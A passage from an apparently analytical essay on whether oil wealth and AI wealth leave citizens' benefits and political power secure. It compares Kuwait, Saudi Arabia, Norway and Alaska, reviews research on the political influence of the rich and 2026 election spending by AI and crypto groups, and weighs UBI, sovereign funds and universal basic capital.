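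Palestinians once did much of the work of building modern Kuwait, and about 400,000 lived there by 1990. Some supported Iraq's invasion that year, and after the Iraqis left, Kuwait forced out most of the Palestinians who remained and hired other foreigners. Kuwait needed migrant workers but could replace any particular group of them. People whose work is needed have leverage only if they are hard to replace or able to organise.

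Kuwaiti citizens had more leverage while they had a parliament. The assembly could question ministers and block laws, and for years it refused to let the government borrow. In November 2011 protesters angry about corruption forced their way into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. The protesters wanted a say in government even though they received some of the most generous benefits in the world.

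On 10 May 2024, a month after an election, Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He blamed political deadlock and corruption, according to ABC News' *Kuwait's emir dissolves parliament again, amid political gridlock in oil-rich nation*. Since then the emir and his government have made laws by decree, including one in March 2025 that let the government issue debt for the first time since 2017. Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024) argued that the suspension violated the constitution.

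Emirs had suspended the assembly twice before, in 1976 and 1986, and it came back both times. The second return followed a bargain made in October 1990, while Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait. The exiled ruling family met opposition leaders in Jeddah and promised to restore the constitution, and Kuwaitis voted again in 1992. The family made that promise when it badly needed its people's loyalty, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict.

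The present emir has faced no such pressure. In September 2026 Kuwait's highest court sentenced several former members of the assembly to between one and three years in prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). The charges included challenging the emir's powers and spreading false news, and one case concerned posts criticising compulsory fingerprinting.

### How Kuwait took citizenship away

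In 2024 the government also set up a committee to review the nationality file of every Kuwaiti. By the end of that year it had stripped more than 35,000 people of their citizenship, and by August 2025 about 50,000. The government says it is rooting out forgery and fraud, but nearly 29,000 of them were foreign-born women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men, in some cases decades earlier. Amnesty reports that the authorities applied changes in the law retroactively.

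New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes Sharifa, a 60-year-old widow who grew up in Kuwait and was married to a Kuwaiti for 21 years. At the end of 2024 she found her name on a list of people who had lost their citizenship. In DAWN's *A Crisis of Statelessness*, Al-Sayed says that officers shackled her hands and feet and drove her to the airport for deportation to Egypt without letting her say goodbye to her daughters. Her bank accounts in Kuwait are frozen, and she has not received the wages she was owed.

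The campaign widened in 2026. In May a new law extended the government's power to revoke citizenship to "Kuwaitis by origin", who are citizens by descent, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights. On 28 July the blogger Mansoor Al-Muhareb took a list of political demands to the Kuwaiti embassy in London, where staff refused to accept it. Seven hours later the emir's government revoked his citizenship, along with that of four other activists in exile and a cleric, the centre reports in *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026).

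In August Kuwait's government approved amendments that take political rights away from naturalised citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). In October it stripped at least 415 more people of citizenship, reportedly including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, while it was trying to attract wealthy foreigners, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported that the government published the names of another 33 on 6 December.

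Nobody outside the government knows the exact total. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights cites an estimate of more than 71,059 people, or about 4.6% of citizens. With dependants and descendants, the total could be 250,000 or 300,000, nearly one Kuwaiti in five.

The Kuwaiti government has eased the effects of revocation for some people. It opened an online portal for appeals in May 2025. It also promised that women who had become citizens through marriage would keep the same benefits if they "regularised their status", which means cooperating with the revocation, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). These women may end up with the same income as before, but it now depends on a ministry's decision to keep paying rather than on a right.

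### What is a benefit worth if the state can cancel membership?

Suppose a Kuwaiti family receives benefits worth $20,000 a year and expects to pass them on to its children. If the family values money less the longer it has to wait, at a rate of 3% a year, the benefits are worth about $667,000 today. Now suppose that each year there is also some chance of losing them for good. The value becomes

V = b / (r + q)

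where b is the yearly benefit, r is the discount for waiting and q is the yearly chance of loss. Losing 4.6% of citizens over about two and a half years works out at roughly 1.8% a year. At that risk the family's benefits are worth about $417,000, so a risk that sounds small has wiped out more than a third of their value.

The average obscures large differences in the risk of losing citizenship, which was very high for women naturalised through marriage and probably close to zero for a well-connected man from an old Kuwaiti family. People can also lower their own risk by keeping quiet. Al-Muhareb might still be a citizen if he had stayed at home on 28 July. A family that wants to protect its $667,000 therefore has a reason to avoid politics, even if nobody ever threatens it. Pettit had this pressure in mind when he wrote about slaves who flatter kindly masters.

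A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship can lose nearly everything at once, because her job, house, school place and right to live in the country all depend on it. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil money, held assets worth about 640% of annual national output at the end of 2025, according to the IMF. That is about $1 trillion, or roughly $650,000 per citizen, but no citizen owns a share that she could sell or take abroad.

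Expelling 5% of citizens from a country that lives on oil leaves about 5% more for everyone else, whereas in a country that lives on its people's work, it makes the rest poorer. There is no evidence that Kuwait's government began its campaign to save money, but it had less to lose than a government that needed those people's taxes.

The money is fairly secure, and Kuwaitis' benefits are at far more risk from their own government than from a shortage of oil money. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and stopped all of Kuwait's oil exports, and the World Bank's *Kuwait* forecast in April that the economy would shrink by 6.4% that year. Even so, the fund could have paid for more than twelve years of government spending at the 2025 rate with no further earnings.

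### Saudi Arabia: generous in a crisis, then taxing without a vote

Early in 2011, protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in new spending, around a fifth of annual national output. The promises included half a million homes, a minimum wage for government employees, two months' extra pay and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March, but police filled the streets of Riyadh and hardly anyone came. In the Eastern Province, home to many of the country's Shia minority, protests went on for months and security forces shot demonstrators dead.

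Abdullah combined payments with repression, as Qaboos had in Oman. But the payments did not guarantee how much Saudis would get after the danger had passed and oil revenue fell. Oil dropped from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. The government raised the prices of petrol, electricity and water, and in September 2016 it cut the allowances that made up a large part of many state employees' pay. In January 2018 it introduced a 5% value-added tax. When oil prices collapsed again in 2020, it tripled the tax to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month.

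Saudis had some influence over these decisions. In April 2016 the king dismissed the water minister after people complained online about their bills. A year later the king restored the allowances after people called on social media for demonstrations. He announced the 1,000-riyal payment within days of introducing the new tax, and the government began sending cash to poorer households. Rulers who do not face elections may still watch what people say and try to keep them happy.

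But Saudis could not make the king do any of this, and the 2020 tax increase stayed in place. The king appoints all 150 members of the assembly that advises him on laws, and the state bans political parties and protests. It also decides how much criticism to allow. In September 2017 it arrested the economist Essam al-Zamil, who had questioned the official plan to sell shares in Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

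Social freedoms came in the same way. In June 2018 Saudi women gained the right to drive, which improved millions of lives. A few weeks earlier, the police had arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. The government did not want the change to look like something campaigners had won.

Taxation has not brought Saudis representation so far, which fits Waterbury's doubt that Middle Eastern taxes lead people to hold governments to account. Part of the reason may be that Saudis pay value-added tax, which shoppers can withhold only by not buying the taxed goods, whereas merchants in old Kuwait could threaten to move their boats to another port.

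### Norway: a parliament older than the oil

The oil company Phillips found Norway's first large oilfield in late 1969. By then Norway's constitution was 155 years old, its governments had been answerable to parliament for 85 years, and women had voted in national elections since 1913. The country also had strong unions and an experienced civil service. Parliament set the terms for oil companies from the start, and today they pay 78% tax on their profits from the Norwegian continental shelf.

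Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. At the end of 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The finance ministry sets the investment rules and answers to parliament for them, and a branch of the central bank runs the portfolio. The fund invests only abroad, mainly to keep oil money from pushing up wages and prices at home. Investing abroad also makes it harder for a minister to use the fund to reward friendly Norwegian firms.

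Norwegians get no cheque from the fund. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund doesn't shrink. The rate was 4% a year until 2017, when the government lowered it to 3%. Three per cent of $2 trillion is about $60 billion, or almost $11,000 a person, and it pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget.

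Norway's spending rule is a political guideline that a majority in parliament could abandon. Governments may exceed it in a bad year, as they did during the pandemic in 2020. It has lasted because the main parties keep agreeing to it. The right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, but after it entered government in 2013, its own finance minister cut the rate to 3%.

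Norwegians, like Kuwaitis, have no personal claim on their country's fund. Norway's parliament can also reduce benefits. Since a 2011 reform, yearly pensions for people retiring at a given age have shrunk as life expectancy has risen. But the parties negotiated that reform in public, voters could have removed them from office for it, and Norwegians who opposed it did not risk losing their citizenship.

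Norway's state still needs its people's work, because income tax and a 25% value-added tax on most goods supply much more of its budget than the oil fund does. Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can save and share a large windfall, but not that a democracy would do so well if the windfall paid for everything.

### Alaska: a cheque that legislators resize every year

Alaska became a state in 1959, nine years before oil companies found the giant Prudhoe Bay field. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings, but it cannot spend the royalties deposited there without another statewide vote. Since 1982 the state has sent an equal dividend each year to nearly every resident, including children.

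Alaska first planned to pay people more the longer they had lived there, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unfairly. Today a newcomer who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay qualifies for the same dividend as someone whose family has been there for generations. In Kuwait, a woman could lose her citizenship after decades of marriage to a citizen. Alaska cannot expel anyone from membership, because US citizens can live in any state.

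Alaska law set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. People came to treat the dividend as theirs. In 1999, when politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the earnings to pay for government, 83% said no.

Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. It held that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and that the governor could veto it, so nobody could enforce the formula even though it was still law.

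The dividend has been one of the main fights in Alaskan politics ever since. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to pay the full amount set by the formula. To fund it, he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, much of it for the state university, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. He restored some of the money, and the 2019 dividend was about $1,600. The dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and the governor and legislators faced re-election, and fell to $1,000 in 2025.

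In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for a $1,000 dividend and another $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, calculates in *The Friday column* that the dividend formula would have paid about $3,900. In White (2026), *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, a financial adviser suggests $400 each for spending, saving and splurging. That is good advice for a bonus, but $1,200 a year is not enough to live on.

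Alaska's Permanent Fund had grown to $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2026 dividends to residents cost about $720 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion. Most of the rest pays for schools, police and other services, in a state with no personal income tax or statewide sales tax.

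Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who calls the cut the most regressive tax ever proposed. Each person loses the same amount, whatever their income. A family of four that receives $1,200 per person instead of $3,900 loses $10,800, which is 36% of an income of $30,000 but under 4% of an income of $300,000. Defenders of the cut can reply that poorer families also rely more on public schools and services, but legislators could have paid for them with an income tax, which would have taken more from people who could afford it.

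Alaskans have voted, sued and organised, yet the dividend is still less than a third of the amount set by the formula. Democracy gave them a say in the decision but did not make the payment secure. Voters have, however, protected the fund, which no governor can spend in a bad year.

### Are people in these places content?

The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by people's answers to the Cantril ladder question. In 2025 Norway came 7th, with an average of about 7.3 out of 10. Kuwait came 30th and Saudi Arabia 32nd, both with about 6.6, just below the United States at 6.7. So people in two monarchies where nobody can vote out the ruler reported being almost as satisfied as Americans, which supports the optimists about abundance as far as contentment is concerned.

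Norway's lead over the Gulf is weak evidence about oil funds, because Finland came first and Denmark second without anything like Norway's oil wealth. The Kuwaiti average also covers foreigners, who outnumber citizens by more than two to one, so it may not describe either group well. Barnard notes that expatriates regularly rank Kuwait last of 53 countries in a separate survey by InterNations, a network for people living abroad. Some people may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer in a country that imprisons critics of the emir.

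The report does not rank Alaska separately. Alaska came first among US states in Gallup's well-being index for 2014, two years before the dividend cut. But the index also covers health, friendships and community, so the dividend may have contributed little to that ranking.

| | Contentment | Security of benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | About 6.6 out of 10, with citizens and migrants mixed together | Plenty of money, but the state has revoked the citizenship of at least 50,000 people | The emir and his government, by decree since 2024 |
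| Saudi Arabia | About 6.6 | The state raised benefits in 2011, then cut subsidies and allowances and taxed spending | The king and crown prince |
| Norway | About 7.3 | A spending rule that parties have kept since 2001, though parliament could drop it | Parliament, which voters elect |
| Alaska | No comparable score | A protected fund, but a dividend that changes every year | The legislature and governor, whom voters elect |

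### What four cases can show

A few cases can disprove a claim about all countries. Kuwait shows that a state rich enough to support everyone in comfort can still have reason to take that comfort away. Norway and Alaska show that people can live partly on resource revenue and keep their say in how the government spends it.

Four cases cannot show why the outcomes differ. Norway may have done well because democracy came before oil, and Masi and Ricciuti's results suggest the same. But Norway was also a fairly equal country with high literacy, in a region of stable democracies. Alaska belongs to a larger country whose courts and army it doesn't control. Kuwait has powerful neighbours, one of which invaded it, and Saudi Arabia has to share its oil among many more citizens than Kuwait does. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

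All four governments also still need people in ways that a fully automated state might not. Kuwait comes closest to living without its citizens' labour, but four-fifths of its working citizens work for the state, and the emir relies on many of them to run his ministries and police. This reliance did not protect the people who lost their citizenship. Most of those whose status is known were women who had married into the country, and others were activists abroad, so the government could act against them without alarming the officials and police officers it depended on.

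## Does private wealth turn into political power in rich democracies?

The state holds the oil money in Kuwait and Norway, whereas private owners hold most AI wealth in the United States and live under governments that voters can remove. The oil record is therefore little evidence of whether such owners could get their way despite elections. Mowshowitz, who would let Larry Page's heirs own galaxies, grants that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power". He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up news media. Graham now says he has seen all three, though he thinks most billionaires still just want to work on their gadgets.

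### Five ways to turn money into influence

The most visible way to turn wealth into political power is to pay for election campaigns. American law limits how much a person can give a candidate, but not how much a person can give a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

Lobbying influences politicians between elections. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested how much donations increase access. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns, and mentioned the donations to a random selection of the offices. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but lawmakers who mostly meet donors will know donors'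 problems best.

A rich person can also buy a news outlet. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared television stations that the conservative Sinclair group bought in 2017 with rival stations in the same markets. The acquired stations cut local coverage, gave more time to national politics and moved to the right.

Companies can threaten to invest elsewhere. In May 2018 Seattle's council passed a tax of $275 a year per employee on large firms to pay for housing and homeless services. Amazon had already paused planning for a new office tower in protest, and the council repealed the tax within a month.

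Finally, a government can come to depend on one supplier. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He changed his mind within hours. A government that ran its army and tax office on one company's AI would have much more to fear from such a threat.

Advertising and media ownership work only if they change voters' minds, but a company that threatens to leave or to switch off a service does not have to persuade voters.

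### Whose opinions become law?

The best-known attempt to measure the influence of the rich is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, he estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people at the 90th percentile, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Gilens and Page added a measure of which major interest groups supported or opposed each change.

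Gilens and Page estimated how much each group's support for a policy change affected its adoption when the other groups' support stayed the same. The estimate was 0.76 for affluent Americans, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people in the middle, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The government adopted about 18% of changes when only a fifth of affluent Americans favoured them, and about 45% when four-fifths did. In a reply to critics quoted by Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page say that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

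Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to count how often each group got its way. Majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

| Where majorities disagreed | Policies | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 (37%) |
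| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 (26%) |

Both groups were better at blocking changes than at winning them. This makes it less likely that a majority will vote itself a share of AI wealth, because a new levy would be a change, and the rich would probably oppose it. Still, a quarter of the changes that only the rich opposed went through, and Branham and colleagues found no sign that the rich did especially well on economic policy. The rich also won some liberal policies, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486.

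In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns explains how middle-income people can get the policies they want even if politicians ignore them. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but school funding has more support in each group, so politicians who could act on only one policy would choose schools whichever group they followed. In Gilens's data, the two groups' support for policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it always rises and falls in step. The correlation is still 0.68 on policies where the groups differ by more than 10 points. Enns concludes that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed middle-income people and ignored the rich.

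These critics weaken the claim that the rich rule America, but they don't show that politicians listen to the middle. If the middle and the affluent nearly always want the same policies, politicians could ignore the middle for years without it noticing until its preferences changed. Today both groups live mostly on wages, and many in both own homes and some shares. Under full automation, the poorer half might live on payments that the owners of the machines had to fund, and the two sides would agree much less often.

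The data also leave out the people who matter most for AI, technology billionaires. The 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which two well-paid professionals could earn together. National surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their opinions, and they ask only about proposals that somebody has already made. If a rich donor quietly kept a tax off the agenda, that tax might never appear among the 1,779 questions.

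Political parties partly explain whose preferences become policy when groups disagree. Adding party leaders' positions to Gilens and Page's data shows that Democratic leaders agreed with the middle class more often than with the affluent, while Republican leaders sided with business. Comparisons of taxes and spending across rich democracies also find that policy mostly serves the economic interests of the middle class, and that this remained true as pre-tax incomes grew more unequal. The rich also do not vote as a bloc. *Polarization of the Rich* reports that Democrats began winning larger shares of affluent voters in the 1990s and won a majority of them in the 2010s.

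### Unequal countries and elected strongmen

Inequality might also harm democracy without anyone buying influence. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studies democratic erosion, in which elected leaders harass the press, weaken the courts and undermine confidence in elections. Rau and Stokes counted 23 periods of erosion in 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020, which lasted nine years on average.

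They then used a country's Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100, to estimate the chance that its democracy was eroding in a given year. The chance is 4% for Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4% for the United States (38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The risk was also higher in countries where the top 1% held a larger share of income, and in those where it held a larger share of wealth.

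Their results also allow a rough test of whether abundance would help. One of their models takes account of income per person and the calendar year:

log-odds of erosion = 0.071 × Gini − 0.530 × ln(income per person) + 0.180 × year − 362.382

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hundredfold growth would lower the log-odds of erosion by 0.530 × ln(100), or about 2.4, which a 34-point rise in the Gini coefficient would cancel. Trammell and Patel's illustrative figure of 95 is about 57 points above the American one, so growth would offset only about three-fifths of the increase in the log-odds, and the odds of erosion would end up almost five times as high. In a version that leaves out the calendar year, income has almost no effect, so hundredfold growth would offset less than one point. The 1% levy from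 the toy economy would lower the Gini coefficient only from 95 to about 94.

These figures do not support the idea that a country can escape the risk through economic growth. They are not forecasts, however, since no democracy in the data was close to 95 and the effect of income is only borderline significant.

The link between inequality and erosion may not be causal. Rau and Stokes found it in more than 100 models, including one that compares each country only with its own past, a check that Ross's early result on oil failed. But their study covers only 23 periods of erosion and relies on experts' ratings to identify them, and another factor, such as the loss of factory jobs, could cause both inequality and anger at the political system. Schechtl (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and look at income instead of wealth, and uses the fifty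 American states for a better test.

Rau and Stokes suspect that inequality harms democracy mainly by making people resentful and splitting them into hostile parties. A would-be strongman can then tell voters that institutions are corrupt and little is lost if he attacks them. Incomes became more equal under some such leaders, including Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, even as they eroded democracy. So concentrated AI wealth might help to end a democracy even if the owners of that wealth opposed this, and the leader who ended it might take their wealth.

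Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that the timing of AI makes its risks worse. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States had steeply progressive taxes, firm regulation and little inequality by historical standards, which he thinks would probably have contained the damage from AI. But AI has arrived when wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He sees this concentration as both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak enforcement of competition law. On this view, the people who own AI already had political influence before AI made them richer.

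The argument is plausible but hard to test, because so much else has changed. Economic equality did not guarantee political equality in the 1950s, when much of the South kept Black citizens from voting. Krugman also acknowledges that AI might provoke a backlash against the oligarchy. The congressional elections of November 2026 were an early test of that.

### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

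Super PACs from two opposed networks tied to the AI industry spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

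The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes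 partly to anger over data centres. Before the vote, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The cryptocurrency industry spent more and did little better. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, advertised that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that this record is weak evidence of its influence. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. The side that crypto and AI money favoured lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

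A list of wins and losses can't show what effect the money had, because the losers might have lost by more without it. Field experiments are better evidence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 of them and estimated that contacting voters had an average effect of zero on their choice of candidate. Most voters in a general election already know which party they support, so money may have more effect in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party. Of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent on competitive primaries and run-offs, $30.8 million backed winners.

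Donors can also benefit without changing an election's result. White thinks much of the crypto industry's hold on Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its money, a fear that should now be weaker. But the many safe-seat winners who took the industry's help will still vote on its regulation, and their votes over the next two years will be better evidence of its influence than the election results were.

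AI donors partly cancelled one another out because they disagreed about regulating AI. Owners of capital may agree much more about taxes on capital.

### The fight over taxing billionaires

In the same election, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. The health workers' union that proposed it expected to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026).

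A 5% tax that raises $100 billion implies about $2 trillion of wealth, so the billionaires spent about two cents for every hundred dollars they owned. The campaign was worth its cost to them if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by at least 0.4 percentage points. The tax would have been worth about $2,500 to each Californian, mostly as public services, and few people will fund a campaign for that. Making ordinary voters richer would not remove this imbalance, because a few owners would still have far more at stake per person.

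Billionaires also put $159 million into the campaign for a counter-proposal, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. The measure, Proposition 42, bars new taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. It passed narrowly, and only another popular vote can undo it. Owners in California have therefore already made one form of Mowshowitz's small tax harder to pass.

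But the tax also failed for reasons other than money. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state teachers' association and Planned Parenthood all opposed it, and Newsom's office still called it fundamentally flawed after the union offered to cut the rate to 2%. Opponents warned that billionaires would move away and the state would lose their income tax, which is a version of the threat to move investment. Walters (2026) points out in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that Californians have a long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box.

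On the same day, Californians agreed to extend indefinitely a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate on income above that level, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on people earning over $1 million. New York lawmakers passed a tax on luxury second homes worth more than $5 million, Axios reported in May. One billionaire, Tom Steyer, endorsed the California tax.

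Elected governments can still tax the rich, but they have had more success taxing high incomes than very large fortunes. The rich also spent far less fighting the income taxes in Washington and Colorado than billionaires spent in California. The votes do not show how much of the difference came from that money and how much from a one-time tax on assets being a newer and more doubtful idea. Under full automation, though, a tax on income from capital could raise a great deal without taxing assets, and Proposition 42 does not affect income tax.

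### Would richer voters be harder to sway?

Higher living standards might weaken the threat to move investment more than they weaken other forms of political influence. Seattle's council feared losing jobs, but people who did not need a job would have less reason to mind if a company left. The votes against data centres suggest that many Americans are already willing to turn investment away. But the threat would grow stronger if people lived on payments funded by taxing the companies that might leave, because a state that relied on one large AI company for tax revenue could lose everybody's income at once.

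Campaign money is a harder case. In the toy economy, the poorer half could spend more on politics than before while its share of the total fell sharply. Abundance helps if candidates need only enough money for voters to hear them, and Brown's victory suggests that a well-known candidate can win despite heavy hostile advertising. It doesn't help if results depend on each side's share of the airtime. Shares certainly matter for lawmakers' time, because a senator has the same number of hours for meetings however rich the country becomes.

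| Route | How higher living standards could weaken it | Evidence that they had |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Voters can fund rival candidates | Spending gaps predict vote shares less well as small donations grow |
| Lobbying | Probably not at all | Repeats of the 191-office experiment find that donors have lost their advantage |
| Media ownership | People can pay for independent news | Audiences leave when a new owner changes the coverage |
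| Threat to move investment | People depend less on local jobs | Places that pay residents a dividend give companies fewer tax breaks than similar places that don't |
| Dependence on a supplier | Not directly; the government needs other suppliers | Agencies can switch to another supplier without interrupting their work |

Researchers could also extend Gilens's data past 2002 to track how closely the preferences of the rich and the middle correlate and how often the middle wins when they disagree. If the correlation fell, the two groups would less often get the same policies merely by agreeing, and the middle's win rate would better show its own influence. A rising win rate as incomes grew would be good evidence for the optimists, while a falling one would mean that people were losing political influence as they got richer.

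The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find the money for health care. Next time it will also have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.

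## Cash, shares or control: could the benefits be made secure?

A tax on the owners of AI could be repealed after any later election, and California's billionaires have shown that owners can campaign to block such taxes in advance. People would be safer if they could keep their share of the wealth even if those in control no longer wanted to give it to them. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control over the machines each would give citizens.

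Their scale starts with philanthropy, where owners give voluntarily. Under a universal basic income (UBI), the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns assets and pays out or spends the returns, as Alaska and Norway do. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every citizen income-earning assets of their own, such as shares. At the far end, citizens would also hold kill switches, devices that let them shut down or even destroy the machines they own.

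| Arrangement | Who holds the machines | How people could lose the benefit | Who decides what the machines do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | The owners stop giving | The owners |
| UBI | Private owners | The government cuts or ends the payment | The owners, within the law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state and private owners | The government spends the fund or cuts the payout | The fund's managers and private shareholders |
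| UBC | Citizens and private owners | The state confiscates or taxes the shares, or people sell them | Shareholders, in proportion to their votes |
| UBC with kill switches | Citizens and private owners | Someone seizes or disables the switches | Shareholders, but citizens can stop their own machines |

These arrangements do about equally well on the contentment test, because $20,000 buys the same things whether it comes as a gift, a benefit or a dividend. UBC might do slightly worse than the others, because families who sold their shares before a boom would see neighbours who kept theirs become richer than them. Luttmer's American study and the first Kenyan experiment suggest that the sellers would mind.

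The arrangements differ much more on the withdrawal test. Imas told Patel that he worries about UBI because people who can no longer sell their labour would depend on whoever held office. Under UBC, each person would be an ordinary shareholder with property rights. Trammell and Ho add that a company owes its shareholders dividends wherever it moves, whereas a government can tax only what happens within its reach. Courts also protect property better than benefits. Alaska's legislature can cut the dividend in any budget, but if it took shares out of residents' own accounts, the US Constitution would require it to compensate them. The legislature could still tax the income from those shares.

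UBC does not always do better than a state fund on the decision test. Hundreds of millions of small shareholders would struggle to agree, and a government could hand out non-voting shares. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than scattered shareholdings.

They also ask why a government should hand out shares when it could pay cash and let people buy their own. Some people would save too little, and large investors can get into private companies that small savers can't. Shares also affect the balance of power between citizens and the big owners. An American who sells her stake gets the money and barely changes that balance, but if 340 million people do the same, the big owners end up with all the shares. Wide ownership may protect even people who own no shares, so individuals have too little reason to pay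 for it.

### Which taxes would still work?

A government has to raise money before it can pay a basic income or buy shares for its citizens. In the same discussion with Patel, Trammell suggested taxing broadly and then buying shares in companies such as Anthropic, rather than seizing a firm just because it is well known.

Most governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise as a share of output:

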